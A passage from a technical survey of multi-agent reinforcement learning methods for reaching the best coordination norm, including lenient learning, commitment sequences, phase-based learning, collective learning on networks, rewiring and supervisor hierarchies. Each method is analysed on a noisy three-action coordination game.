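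Most of the settings can stay at their defaults. In twelve test games, Wei and Luke never had to change more than one. Usually it was θ, and in two games it was a factor that scales exploration. The right θ varied enormously, as their settings for the one-state games show. Each run lasted 15,000 rounds:

| Game | θ | Plays of an action before half of its low payoffs count | Runs that reached a best outcome, out of 10,000 |
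|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, fixed payoffs | 10,000,000 | 3,920 | 9,999 |
| Climbing, partially stochastic | 1,000 | 2,090 | 9,930 |
| Climbing, fully stochastic | 10 | 1,170 | 9,016 |
| Penalty game, penalty of 10 | 1 | 710 | 9,999 |

Each tenfold increase in θ extends lenience by about 460 plays. In the climbing games, the best amount of lenience fell as payoffs became noisier. Wei and Luke found the best values of θ by tuning on games whose best outcome they knew. Someone with a simulator and the payoff table can do the same, but agents learning in the field cannot tell from their own payoffs which θ they need. On the fully stochastic game, even the tuned LMRL2 scored slightly below the original algorithm's 93.5%, although its runs were twice as long.

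### Cooling too fast or too slowly

If lenience ends before the partner has settled, the agent starts averaging rewards while its partner still plays roughly uniformly, and relative overgeneralization returns. With a cooling factor of 0.9 in the original algorithm, the ratio passes 0.1 after only 56 plays of an action.

An agent that stays lenient too long keeps choosing actions because of lucky payoffs. With a factor of 0.9995, the ratio would take 11,900 plays to reach 0.1, but a run lasts only 7,500 rounds. Two agents playing b would still value it at nearly 14 when the run ended. This matters for anyone repeating the early experiments, because Sullivan and colleagues give 0.9995 as the cooling factor but no starting temperature. If the temperature started at 500, that factor would keep the agents lenient for the whole run.

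Wei and Luke varied the cooling factor together with the temperature at which exploration stops. Failures were often least common with factors of about 0.996 to 0.998 and more common with lower or higher ones. When the temperature dropped too quickly, lenience ran out before the estimate for the best action had time to rise.

They also found that agents can reach the best outcome and then lose it if lenience fades while they are still exploring. In one run of the fully stochastic game without the switch to pure exploitation, both agents rated action a highest at around round 2,000. With little lenience left, each then lowered its estimate for a when the other's exploration led to poor rewards, and by about round 2,500 both had moved to action c. Stopping exploration at a mean temperature of 2 prevented most such losses, but not all, because the two agents do not stop in the same round and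 a run of bad draws can still lower the estimate for a too far. Stopping too early does not always ruin a run, because a pair stuck on a worse action keeps lowering its estimate for that action and may later switch to a.

Long lenience also delays the choice between two best norms. In a run of the penalty game with θ at ten million, both agents valued a and c at nearly 10 until about round 6,500. One then settled on a, and the other followed about 250 rounds later. With θ between 1 and 100,000, all 1,000 runs at each setting ended at a best outcome. In the three-action game, such a delay would reduce payoffs more, because the mismatch penalty is three times as large.

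Wei and Luke suggest letting one agent settle faster, so that the other only has to adapt to it. When they paired LMRL2 with a distributed Q-learner, which settles quickly, all 10,000 runs of the penalty game succeeded, but only two of 10,000 runs succeeded in the fully stochastic climbing game.

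## Agreeing when to explore and when to hold still

Lenient learners wait for their partners to settle on an action without knowing when that will happen. Agents can avoid this guesswork by agreeing beforehand on periods in which each keeps to one action. They can then average out payoff noise without seeing one another's actions, but they have to play some penalized combinations of actions long enough to measure them.

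### How long the measuring takes

Suppose two agents hold still at a for n rounds and at b for another n. Each payoff at a lies 2 from its average and each payoff at b lies 7 from its average, so the variances are 4 and 49. The difference between the two measured averages has a standard error of √(53/n), and the true difference is 3. That equals two standard errors when

n = 4 × 53 / 3² ≈ 23.6

The agents therefore need about 24 plays of each. Even then, b's average comes out above a's about 2% of the time. Requiring a gap of three standard errors would take 53 plays of each. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from b. If matching on b paid 6 or 8 instead of 0 or 14, three plays of each would be enough instead of 24.

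Agents that know nothing about the game have to measure every joint action, meaning every combination of one action per agent. Nine pairs take 216 rounds, and the 36 pairs of the six-action game take 864. When more agents play in the same round, the number of joint actions multiplies:

| Agents in the game | Joint actions, three actions each | Rounds | Joint actions, six actions each | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
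| 2 | 9 | 216 | 36 | 864 |
| 3 | 27 | 648 | 216 | 5,184 |
| 5 | 243 | 5,832 | 7,776 | 186,624 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.4 million | 60 million | 1.5 billion |

The search also lowers the agents' payoffs while it lasts. In the three-action game, 48 of the 216 rounds incur the mismatch penalty, and each agent's total for the search averages −792. Staying at b would have earned each agent 1,512. Agents then earn 3 more per round at a best norm than at b, so they need another 768 rounds to make up the difference. In the six-action game, a third of the pairs incur the penalty, and making up the difference takes 4,464 further rounds.

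Agents can reduce this loss by agreeing to abandon a pair of actions as soon as it gives a reward below −10. Only a against c gives a reward that low, and it always does, so both agents move on in the same round even if their rewards are drawn separately. The search then takes 170 rounds, and the agents recover the reward lost during it after about 200 more. With separate draws, a cut-off at zero would be risky because one agent could receive −5 and move on while the other received 5 and stayed.

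A designer who knows that the best norm has everyone playing the same action can shorten the search much further. The agents need to measure only three joint actions, however many agents there are. This takes 72 rounds and earns 648, compared with 504 for staying at b over the same rounds, so the agents lose nothing by searching. This works only if the agents use the same names for their actions, or at least the same order.

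### Commitment sequences

Kapetanakis, Kudenko and Strens built a shared protocol from commitment sequences, which are lists of rounds in which an agent commits to repeating one action. All agents schedule their sequences by the same rule, so the group plays a single joint action throughout each sequence. No agent knows which joint action it is, but each knows that the payoffs in the sequence are fair samples of that joint action's payoff.

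Sequences can overlap in time. One might occupy rounds 1, 3, 6 and 10, and another rounds 2, 5 and 9. Each has to end or spread out to leave rounds for new ones. The agents choose actions for the first sequences at random and later reuse the action from the sequence with the highest average.

In the three-action game, a random sequence has a 2/9 chance of landing on a best norm, so twelve sequences give a 95% chance that at least one does. At 24 rounds each, they take 288 rounds. This is longer than trying all nine pairs, but the agents do not need to know how many actions their partners have. With separate draws, they need a rule for ties between a and c, such as taking the earliest sequence whose average is within 1.5 of the best.

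In their experiments, agents almost always converged to the best joint action, even in difficult stochastic games with high mismatch penalties. This result is stronger than those for most of the optimistic rules, but it comes from tests, not from a proof that covers every game.

The layout of the sequences determines how accurate the agents' common clock has to be. Suppose the agents use solid blocks of 24 rounds and one agent is a round late. If that agent was playing c in the previous block, the block at a includes one round with an average payoff of −30, which lowers the block's average from 10 to 8.3. That is still better than b. With a lag of two rounds, the average falls to 6.7 and b looks better. If the sequences alternate from round to round, a lag of one round can misalign all of them.

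### Setting a norm aside once the agents have found it

Exploring selfish reinforcement learning, a method Verbeeck introduced in 2004, avoids measuring every joint action. The agents begin as ordinary independent learners, settle on an equilibrium, and record its reward. At least two of them then remove the action they played there from their own lists, and all of them start learning again. The smaller game has different equilibria, so the group settles on a new one. After several phases, the agents compare their records and return to the actions that gave the highest reward.

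The procedure suits the three-action game well. Learners will probably settle on b first. Removing it eliminates the action that had pulled them away from a and c, and leaves only those two for the next phase. If they then settle on a and remove it, only c remains, so they visit all three norms. Averaging 24 payoffs at each would take 72 rounds, plus the time they need to settle.

While the agents are settling in the second phase and both choose evenly between a and c, each loses 10 per round on average. The procedure can also fail if the phase ends before they agree. Suppose one agent is at a and the other at c when it is time to remove an action. The first is left with c and the second with a, so they mismatch throughout the third phase. Their best recorded result is then the 7 from the first phase, so they return to the safe norm.

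The agents must therefore share the timing of the phases, and the phases must be long enough. The procedure also works best when different equilibria use different actions, as they do here. If a lesser equilibrium shares an action with the best one, an agent may remove an action the group still needs. Verbeeck and her colleagues adapted the method to games with several stages, and Verbeeck, Nowé and Peeters published a paper on such games in AISB's *Fourth Symposium on Adaptive Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2004).

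### Keeping a policy fixed for a whole phase

Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, proved that independent learners can find the best outcome when all they share is the length of their phases. Each agent has a baseline policy, which assigns an action to every state of the environment. In the three-action game, the baseline is simply one action. In terms of payoffs (the paper uses costs), each agent does the following:

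1. During a phase, it plays its baseline with probability 1 − ρ, picks an action at random with probability ρ, and learns Q-values.
2. At the end, it takes the learned value of the baseline as a score. It compares this score with an aspiration level, which is its highest score from the last W phases minus a small tolerance.
3. If the score reaches the level, the agent keeps its baseline or moves to a better reply. With a small probability γ, it instead picks a baseline at random.
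4. If the score falls short, it picks a baseline at random with a larger probability κ. Otherwise it may follow any update rule that the designer chooses.
5. It resets its Q-values and starts the next phase.

Q-values change every round, while baselines change only between phases. Within a phase, each agent therefore faces the unchanging environment that ordinary Q-learning requires. Because γ is much smaller than κ, groups abandon poor baselines quickly and good ones rarely.

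The guarantee covers common interest games, in which the same outcomes are best for every agent. The designer can bring the long-run probability of a best joint policy as close to 1 as desired by making γ small enough relative to κ and making W and the phases long enough. The agents must also be able to get from any state to any other, and ρ and the tolerances must stay below limits that depend on the game. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe this as the first formal guarantee of its kind for independent learners in games with changing states. In their model, payoffs depend only on the state and the actions, so the theorem as stated does not cover the three-action game's random payoffs. Extending it to them looks routine, since Q-learning averages over noise within a phase.

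The limit on ρ matters in the three-action game. When the partner explores at rate ρ, the score is 10 − 50ρ/3 at norm a and 7 − 14ρ/3 at norm b, so the two are equal at ρ = 0.25. Above that rate, the safe norm, b, scores higher, even though a remains the best reply to a partner at norm a until ρ reaches 0.53.

Some exploration also slows the measurement. At ρ = 0.05, the scores are 9.17 and 6.77, and the partner's occasional mismatches add variance. Separating the scores by two standard errors takes about 58 plays of each baseline, compared with 24 when both agents hold completely still. Estimating the alternatives takes longer, because each comes up in only one round in 60, so an agent needs about 1,440 rounds to play a given alternative 24 times.

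The limited memory W ensures that a lucky score eventually drops out of the comparison. If a phase lasts only 24 rounds and nobody explores, the average at b reaches 10.5 or more about 1% of the time. An agent that remembered such a score forever would treat the true value of a best norm as inadequate.

Yongacoglu and colleagues tested the method with two agents in a game with two states, one best policy and three lesser equilibria. They used phases of 5,000 or 10,000 rounds. In one version, the agents had the best policy in 63.8% of phases with γ = 0.05 and in 97.2% with γ = 0.001. In another version, that share rose from 43.2% to 95.2%.

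A small γ can slow learning at the start. Suppose the agents begin at b, have never scored higher, and change baselines only through random picks. With γ = 0.001, they change baselines about once every 750 phases, or every 3.75 million rounds if each phase lasts 5,000 rounds. Once the score falls short, agents that always respond by picking at random need 4.5 phases on average to reach a best norm. If ten agents had to match at once, that average would rise to about 29,500 phases.

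A designer who knows the best norm's approximate payoff can set a fixed aspiration level instead. Here, an agent's score covers all its payoffs, including those from its own exploration. At ρ = 0.05 in the three-action game, the score is about 8.4 at a best norm and 6.5 at the safe norm, so a level of 7.5 separates them. If the phases are long enough, and random changes by agents above the level die out fast enough, the group converges with probability 1 to a joint policy that reaches the level. A level of 6 would let the agents stop at the safe norm. At a level of 9, no norm would be good enough, and the agents would be guaranteed only to reach some equilibrium.

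*Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) also addresses what an agent treats as good enough. An agent keeps its policy when it is close to a best reply to the others, and may search otherwise. The paper proves that in every two-player game, and in every symmetric game with any number of players, some sequence of such changes leads from any starting point to an approximate equilibrium. For symmetric games, it also gives an independent learning method, again using phases, that reaches such an equilibrium with high probability. In the three-action game, b is the best reply to b, so agents at the safe norm would have no reason to search. The earlier method can get them to leave b because it compares payoffs with what they have achieved before.

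### Following one plan for joint actions

Agents that share more than a clock can find the best outcome faster. In *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003) studied games in which all players receive the same payoff. Their agents agree on an order among themselves and write each joint action as a list of action numbers in that order. In a two-agent game, (3,4) means that the first agent plays its third action and the second plays its fourth. An agent does not need to know what its partner's fourth action is.

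Every agent then runs an identical copy of R-MAX, a learning method that treats each joint action that hasn't been tried enough as if it gave the maximum possible payoff. R-MAX picks a joint action, and each agent plays its own part. Because the agents all receive the same payoff, their tables stay identical. In the three-action game, the assumed maximum of 14 makes them try all nine pairs of actions. If they count a pair as known after 24 plays, they follow a best norm from about round 217, with a small chance of error.

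The learning time is polynomial in the size of the problem, and the average payoff is close to the best possible with high probability. This is more useful to a designer than a guarantee that holds only in the long run. But the agents still keep a table with one entry per joint action, so the table grows with the size of the group.

*Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* also covers agents that have not agreed on an order. Each agent draws a new order at random for each trial, and they run enough trials that all of them are likely to draw the same order at least once. With two agents, each guesses whether it is first or second, and the guesses are compatible half the time. The chance that they are never compatible in ten trials is about one in a thousand. In the three-action game, incompatible guesses would be harmless if both agents numbered their actions the same way. Two agents that both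 believed they were first would always play the same action, avoid the mismatch penalty and still find action a or c.

The agents must receive the same payoff draw in each round. With separate draws, they would still complete the 216 measuring rounds in step, because the counts do not depend on payoffs, but they would again need a rule for ties between a and c.

Optimal adaptive learning, which Wang and Sandholm proposed in 2002, handles such ties directly but requires agents to see one another's actions. Each agent estimates the payoff of every joint action, then builds a simplified game in which joint actions with estimates close to the best get a payoff of 1 and all others get 0. In the three-action game with a cut-off of 1.5, accurate estimates give 1 to (a,a) and (c,c) and 0 to everything else. Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, a now has an expected payoff of 1/3 and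 b has 0, so agents are no longer drawn towards b.

The agents choose their actions in the simplified game using a version of adaptive play, Young's model in which agents best-reply to a random sample of recent rounds. Random sampling lets them escape repeated mismatches, and a bias towards recently reached best outcomes keeps them coordinated afterwards. The cut-off has to shrink over time, but more slowly than the errors in the estimates, so that it excludes b without separating a from c by accident. The agents also have to keep trying every joint action. Under these conditions, they converge to a best outcome with probability 1. Yongacoglu and colleagues note that this result also covers team games with several states, in which all agents receive the same payoffs.

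Agents that can see each other's actions may not need such elaborate methods. In *Baselines for Joint-Action Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, Carpenter and Kudenko found that several simple joint-action learners performed very well compared with optimal adaptive learning and kept convergence guarantees. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, Bab and Brafman (2008) ran an extensive experimental study because, they argued, convergence results give no clue to practical performance.

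### Could slow, careless learners do without a schedule?

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates two agents in a repeated stag hunt, and its results seem to suggest that agents can reach the better norm without any agreement. An agent always gets 1 for hunting hare, and gets 4 for hunting stag if the other agent does too and 0 otherwise. Each agent starts with a 0.5 probability of hunting stag. After every round, it raises the probability of the action it just played by an amount that depends on how much that action has earned so far and on a learning rate α.

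Pairs of fast learners (α = 1) that made no mistakes ended at the stag norm in about half of 1,000 runs. With slow learning (α = 0.1), the share rose to about 90%. Moderate error rates also helped fast learners, with the best results when each agent played the opposite of its intended action 20–30% of the time. Slow learning widened the range of helpful error rates to roughly 0–50%. The paper's explanation is that fast learners can commit to hare before they have hunted stag together often enough to discover its value.

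The study also reports an experiment with 45 pairs of people who did not know the payoffs. Both players hunted stag in 56% of 5,186 rounds, both hunted hare in 27%, and they chose differently in the rest. The players could watch each other move during a round, so they had information that independent learners lack.

These results are good evidence that learning too quickly can ruin coordination, but the stag hunt lacks the features that make the three-action game hard. Its payoffs are not random, it has only one best norm, and an agent that tries for stag and fails loses only the payoff it would have earned from hare. Most importantly, stag earns 2 on average against a uniform partner, while hare earns 1. An agent that learns slowly averages over more rounds, which in the stag hunt leads it towards the better norm. In the three-action game, b has the highest average payoff, so learning slowly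 would make the agent prefer the safe norm more reliably.

The learning rule also requires payoffs of zero or more. Adding 40 to every payoff in the three-action game would meet this requirement, but the average payoff for matching would become 50 at a best norm and 47 at the safe norm, a ratio of 1.06. In the stag hunt the ratio was 4, and fast learners still chose the worse norm half the time.

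The error rates that help in the two-action game also don't carry over to the three-action game. With two actions, playing the opposite action 20–30% of the time is equivalent to picking at random with probability 0.4–0.6. The upper part of that range exceeds the three-action game's exploration limit of 0.53.

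## Spreading one norm through random encounters

In the social learning framework of Sen and Airiau, partners change at random from round to round, so an agent has no single partner to adapt to. The population still usually agrees on one norm in simple games. *Emergence of Social Norms through Collective Learning in Networked Agent Societies* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) reports that earlier studies found a norm always emerges when agents learn from random members of the population. But most of this work used games whose norms are all equally good.

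In the three-action game, random partners can make an agent's rewards vary even without noise or exploration. If half of a population has settled on a and half on c, an agent that plays a receives 10 or −30 at random, depending on whom it meets. A learner with a single partner could wait for that partner's exploration to fade, but waiting doesn't help here because the partners have already settled on different actions. Adapting to the last partner doesn't help either, because an agent that switches to c after losing 30 against a c-player loses another 30 when it next meets an a-player.

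### How much depends on the partner

Leung, Hu and Leung, in *Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Q-learning* (2022), worked out how the Q-values in a large population change over time. In their model, each agent picks an action, plays it against m random opponents, and updates its Q-value with the average payoff. Let x be the probability that the agent picks a given action, u the average payoff of that action against the current population, and V the variance of its payoff against one random opponent. In each round, the action's Q-value changes by αx(u − Q) on average, and the variance of the change is

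α²(u − Q)² x(1 − x) + α²xV/m

The first term comes from the agent's own random choice of action, and the second from the random choice of opponents.

If the population plays a, b and c equally often, the payoff variance V is 289 for a and 11 for b without payoff noise, and 332 and 44 with it. The partner's action therefore accounts for 87% of the variance in a's payoffs but only 25% of the variance in b's.

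Meeting 12 partners per round instead of one reduces the standard deviation of a's average payoff from 18.2 to 5.3, if each game has its own payoff draw. The expected payoffs stay at −6.67 for a and 2.33 for b, so the agent only becomes more certain that b is better.

Leung and Hu's team compared the model with simulations of four standard games, including a stag hunt. The model matched the simulations better than an earlier model that assumed infinitely many partners per round, especially when m was small. The number of partners could also change which outcome the population reached. These games had fixed payoffs and no heavy mismatch penalty, so the results don't establish the direction of this effect in the three-action game.

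Even a large set of simulations may miss a norm that emerges only rarely. *Modeling the Emergence and Convergence of Norms* therefore uses recurrence relations to find every norm that a population playing a coordination game can reach.

Random encounters sometimes lead to better outcomes than stable pairs. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) simulated 1,000 players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well by cooperating but each can earn more in a single round by defecting. The average payoff eventually reached the maximum when players met random members of the whole population, but not when they stayed in stable pairs. Random pairing within small groups did not always reach the maximum. Most of the simulated players knew exactly how a small change in strategy would affect their payoffs, whereas learners in the three-action game must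 estimate this from noisy payoffs.

### Comparing total payoffs

The highest-cumulative-reward rule, from *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997), is one of the earliest rules for populations and uses only an agent's own payoffs. An agent keeps its current action until another action has earned a higher total over a fixed number of recent rounds.

They proved that the rule leads a population to a single norm in a class of two-action games. The probability that the agents have reached a norm approaches 1 as they keep playing, and once they reach one, they never leave it. The theorem requires the agents' memory to cover more rounds than there are agents. If matching pays a positive amount on both actions, the two amounts must also be equal, so the theorem does not cover a choice between a best norm and a safe one.

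The proof does not establish how long convergence takes. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that any rule based only on an agent's own history needs at least on the order of n log n meetings for n agents. They then simulated 100 agents in a game that pays 1 for matching and −1 for a mismatch. In each of 4,000 trials, 800 pairs met one after another, so each agent played 16 games on average. More than 85% of the agents ended on the same action in 3,010 trials. When agents cleared their memory after each change of action, this number rose to 3,298, probably because old payoffs came from a population that had since changed.

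In the noise-free version of the three-action game, the rule would almost certainly lead to b. An agent that starts at b receives 7 or 0 each round, so its total for b never falls below zero. Its totals for a and c stay at zero because it has never tried them, so it never switches. If 100 agents choose their first action at random, about 33 start at b and stay there, so the population cannot reach a best norm. With payoff noise, some agents may leave b after a few payoffs of −5, but b still earns more than a or c on average.

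The rule also depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. Adding 40 to every payoff in the three-action game would make them all nonnegative, so no agent would ever leave its first action.

### Watching other pairs

An agent can learn faster if it also sees games it does not play. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Social Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Hao and Leung (2013) varied how much information agents in a large population shared, and tested independent and joint-action learners on several difficult cooperative games. Tang and colleagues summarize the result as better coordination through observation.

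Observing other games works well against payoff noise if agents see both players' actions and the payoffs. A joint-action learner that watches ten other games per round as well as playing its own needs about 20 rounds, instead of 216, to measure all nine pairs of actions.

It helps less with the mismatch penalty, because b has the higher estimated payoff at the start even when the estimates are accurate. To benefit, the agent has to consider only actions that belong to the pairs with the highest payoff, as in optimal adaptive learning.

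Agents can also converge on a or c by observing others. Suppose 52% initially play a and 48% play c. Each round, every agent sees the 20 actions of ten random pairs and adopts the more common action. The share playing a rises to about 57% after one round, 73% after two and 98% after three.

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) proposes that agents use the last actions of an observed pair as a signal for what to play next, so they need no signal from outside the population. Following the signal is stable once everyone does it. However, the paper assumes that agents who reject the signal play the best Nash equilibrium, and learners in the three-action game don't know which one that is.

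### Polling the neighbours

Yu and colleagues replaced meetings between pairs with what they call collective learning. The agents form a network, and each agent keeps separate Q-values for each neighbour. In every round, an agent does the following:

1. For each neighbour, it finds the action with the highest Q-value.
2. It counts these actions as votes and chooses the most common one.
3. It plays that action against all its neighbours.
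4. It updates the Q-values for each neighbour with the payoff from that game.

The voting requires no messages from neighbours, because the agent takes each vote from its own table for that neighbour. But the agent does need to recognize its neighbours and play all of them in each round.

The agent can explore before or after the vote. With local exploration, it sometimes replaces one of the votes with a random action, and with global exploration, it sometimes replaces the final choice.

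Yu and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary pairwise learning in a game that pays 1 for matching and −1 for a mismatch. They used a small-world network, in which most links are local but a few shortcuts keep all agents within a few steps of one another. It had 100 agents with 12 neighbours each on average. All 1,000 runs of each method reached a norm, which they defined as at least 90% of agents choosing the same action:

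| Method | Rounds to reach a norm | Games per agent in that time | Final average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise learning | 33 | about 33 | 0.80 |
| Collective learning, global exploration | 10 | about 120 | 0.80 |
| Collective learning, local exploration | 7 | about 84 | 0.99 |

Collective learning takes fewer rounds but more games, so its advantage depends on whether time or interactions are scarce. Agents converged more slowly in larger populations (the range was 50 to 1,000 agents) and in games with more actions, and faster when they had more neighbours.

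A further test added noise to the payoffs, giving each agent a 20% chance of receiving a payoff shifted up or down by between 1 and 5. As the shifts grew, pairwise learners converged more slowly and less completely, while collective learners slowed only a little.

Local exploration gives a higher final payoff because the other votes usually outnumber a random one, which makes a best norm much easier to maintain. Suppose an agent in the three-action game has 12 neighbours, rates action a highest for all of them, and explores at a rate of 0.3. It plays another action in only about 0.2% of rounds with local exploration, compared with 20% with global exploration.

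It also makes a best norm harder to discover. If 100 such agents have settled on b, two neighbours somewhere in the network match on a or c about once every thousand rounds, compared with about 12 times per round with global exploration.

### Collective learning with a bonus for high payoffs

In Yu's game, both norms were equally good and the penalty for a mismatch was small. *Heuristic collective learning for efficient and robust emergence of social norms* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2015) adapted the method to heavy penalties and random payoffs. It includes both versions of the three-action game, which Yang and colleagues used a year later.

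The modified method scores each action with the FMQ heuristic before the vote, using a separate record of payoffs for each neighbour. The variant with local exploration is called EV-l, and the one with global exploration is called EV-g. Agents also keep separate values for the two roles in a game, so they can learn norms in which the two players act differently, such as one driver yielding to another.

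Hao and colleagues tested the methods on ring, small-world and scale-free networks, and with random partners. In a scale-free network, a few agents have very many links and most have few. The results were the same throughout:

| Method | Matching game | Game that rewards different actions | Three-action game, noise-free | Three-action game, with payoff noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise learning | reached a norm | reached a norm | failed | failed |
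| Collective learning | reached a norm | failed | failed | failed |
| EV-l and EV-g | reached a norm | reached a norm | reached a norm | reached a norm |

In the three-action game, Hao and colleagues count only a and c as norms, so ending at b is a failure. Plain collective learning failed in both versions, which is good evidence that polling neighbours alone does not overcome the mismatch penalty. Agents again converged faster with local than with global exploration.

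The success of EV-l and EV-g with payoff noise is surprising, because the FMQ heuristic favours b against a partner that plays uniformly at random, whatever the value of its weight C. Keeping a separate table for each neighbour may explain part of this success. Against a neighbour that always plays a, the scores are 10 + 6C for a, 2.5C for b and −30 − 10C for c, so the agent votes for a. It likewise votes for b against a neighbour that always plays b. Once each neighbour keeps to one action, the vote therefore goes to the most common action nearby, and b gets no advantage from being the safe choice.

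But this does not explain why the agents always reached a or c, since b would still win wherever it started as the most common action. The two-page paper gives no population size, number of runs or value of C for these tests. The result comes from exactly the game in question, so it is worth trying to reproduce, but a designer should not rely on it before doing so. Agents also need more memory. In the three-action game, an agent that might meet any of 99 others needs up to 594 Q-values, counting both roles, instead of three.

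A longer version, *Efficient and robust emergence of norms through heuristic collective learning* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2017), also examines the effects of population size, neighbourhood size and isolated subpopulations. It again reports that the methods work across different networks.

### Why pockets of a rival norm persist

Many studies count a norm as established when 90% of agents follow it. *Social Instruments for Robust Convention Emergence* (Villatoro, Sabater-Mir and Sen, 2011) examines the remaining 10%. In its simulations of 100 agents, about 99% of scale-free networks failed to reach full agreement within a million rounds. Most agents agreed quickly, but small groups kept a different norm.

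Villatoro and colleagues traced these pockets to the shape of the network. In a "claw", one agent connects several others to the rest of the population. Suppose it has three such neighbours and one neighbour outside the group. If the group shares a norm, the connecting agent matches three of its four neighbours by keeping it, and the others have little reason to change. A "caterpillar" is a chain of agents with such groups attached. They found such structures in 74% of their networks.

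In the three-action game, the mismatch penalty breaks up some pockets but leaves others intact. Suppose a connecting agent and its three dependent neighbours play c, while everyone else, including its one outside neighbour, plays a. The connecting agent earns 3 × 10 − 30 = 0 by playing c, which is no better than playing b. With only two dependent neighbours, it would earn more by switching to b, and they would then follow it. A pocket at b is more robust. With two dependent neighbours and one outside link to an a-player, the connecting agent earns 14 by playing b and 10 by playing a, so it stays at b.

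Pockets can also form in a regular network. Suppose 100 agents stand in a ring, each linked to the five nearest agents on either side, and each plays the best reply to its ten neighbours' latest actions. Where a group of a-players meets a group of b-players, the b-player at the border has five neighbours of each kind. It would earn 50 over ten games by playing a and 35 by playing b, so it switches. The best norm therefore spreads, and six adjacent a-players are enough to convert a ring of b-players. With random partners, about 41% of agents would have to play a before the rest switched.

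The outcome is different where a-players border c-players. The agent at the border has five neighbours of each kind and would lose 100 over ten games by playing a, so it moves to b. A strip of five b-players between the two groups is stable because no a-player then has a c-player as a neighbour. The b-player next to the a-group earns 28 by staying and would earn 20 by playing a, since one of its neighbours plays c. Both best norms, a and c, then survive, and no agent incurs the mismatch penalty that might have revealed the split.

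Gautheron (2025) describes a related competition between local coordination through network contacts and global coordination through factors outside the network. Populations without a network can also stay divided. Arigapudi and colleagues identified a narrow set of games in which a population ends up miscoordinated from almost any starting point. The two players in these games prefer different outcomes, so the three-action game is not one of them.

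### Rewiring and observation

Villatoro and colleagues tested two ways to dissolve pockets. One is *rewiring*, in which an agent drops a neighbour after too many mismatches and links to someone else. The agent can choose the new neighbour at random, ask a neighbour to recommend someone who plays the same action, or get a recommendation from a central system. The central system worked fastest, but asking a neighbour also worked well. But in scale-free networks, such recommendations can cut groups off from the rest of the population.

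With *observation*, an agent sometimes looks at the latest actions of up to ten others and reinforces the most common one. Observing random agents worked better than observing immediate neighbours, because an agent at the edge of a pocket learns little from the agents it already meets. In regular networks, even occasional observation greatly reduced the time to agreement.

The best method combined observation with rewiring. Agents rewired when they observed that they were at the edge of a pocket or part of a structure like the claw. In regular networks, this was no faster than simple rewiring but changed fewer links, in some cases only half as many. Averaged over 25 scale-free networks, it was faster and led to full agreement.

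Adding links also takes effort, so *From Local to Global Norm Emergence* uses a measure based on information entropy to look for a small number of new links that will break up the pockets.

These remedies were designed for norms of equal value, so they bring agreement without favouring the best norm. In the three-action game, an agent that observes mostly b-players reinforces b. Rewiring towards agents that play the same action can leave separate communities playing a, b and c, with no mismatches within each. A designer should therefore use these remedies only once the best norm has a clear lead.

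The rewiring method of Tang and colleagues compares expected payoffs instead of counting mismatches. An agent estimates how often each neighbour plays each action and works out the most it could expect to earn from that neighbour. It then considers replacing the neighbour from whom it would earn least, if the expected gain justifies the cost of a new link. In their simulations, agents using this method earned more on average than agents using the other rewiring strategies they tried.

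In the three-action game, the method assigns a value of 10 to a neighbour that always plays a or always plays c, 7 to one that always plays b, and 0 to one that chooses randomly between a and c. Agents would drop the random neighbour first and then the b-player. Both a and c can still remain in use, because the method assumes that an agent adapts its action to each neighbour. Agents that can do this earn 10 from both a-players and c-players without a common norm, but agents that must choose before they know whom they will meet still have to agree on one.

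## Adding supervisors, and moving a population that has settled badly

Observation and rewiring help a population agree, but they do not steer it towards the best norm. Yang and colleagues added supervisors, which see the payoffs of many agents at once and can tell them which actions to avoid. Populations using their method, hierarchical heuristic learning, reached a best norm in the six-action game with and without payoff noise, though the reason it works is less clear than they suggest.

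### How the supervisors work

The designer first splits the population into clusters. One agent in each cluster acts as its supervisor and also keeps playing as an ordinary agent. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Every agent plays one game and reports its role (row or column player), its action and its payoff to its supervisor.
2. The supervisor moves its own Q-value for each reported action towards the reported payoff.
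3. It adds the FMQ bonus, using the highest payoff for that action in the current round's reports and the share of those reports that reached it.
4. It picks a neighbouring supervisor and blends that supervisor's score for each action with its own.
5. It standardizes the blended scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
6. It forbids every action whose standardized score is below −0.5 (a "rule") and sends out all the standardized scores (the "suggestions").
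7. Each agent adjusts its own FMQ scores and its exploration rate to the suggestions, then chooses among the actions that remain.

In step 4, the neighbour's score gets the weight 1/(1 + e^(−0.1 × D)), where D is the neighbour's score minus the supervisor's own, so the higher score always counts for more. In step 7, the agent multiplies its score for an action by 1 + 0.01d, where d is the suggestion for that action. It also multiplies its exploration rate by 1 − 0.05d, using the d for the action it has just played.

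Suppose a supervisor in the three-action game has blended scores of 10 for a, 0 for b and −30 for c. The standardized scores are 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37, so the supervisor forbids c. If an agent has just played a, it lowers its exploration rate from the starting value of 0.93 to 0.88, and if it has just played c, it raises the rate to 0.99. A second such increase would take the rate above 1, so an implementation needs a cap.

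The suggestions hardly change the agents' scores. With three actions, a standardized score cannot exceed 1.41, so a suggestion raises an agent's own score for an action by at most 1.4%. If the agent's score is negative, recommending the action lowers it further. For example, a strong recommendation changes a score of −10 to −10.14.

Rules have a much larger effect. With three actions, the lowest standardized score is always −0.71 or less unless all three tie, so the supervisor forbids at least one action in every round. When it forbids two, its agents have only one action left, so they stop exploring, whatever their exploration rate.

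### Results in the six-action games

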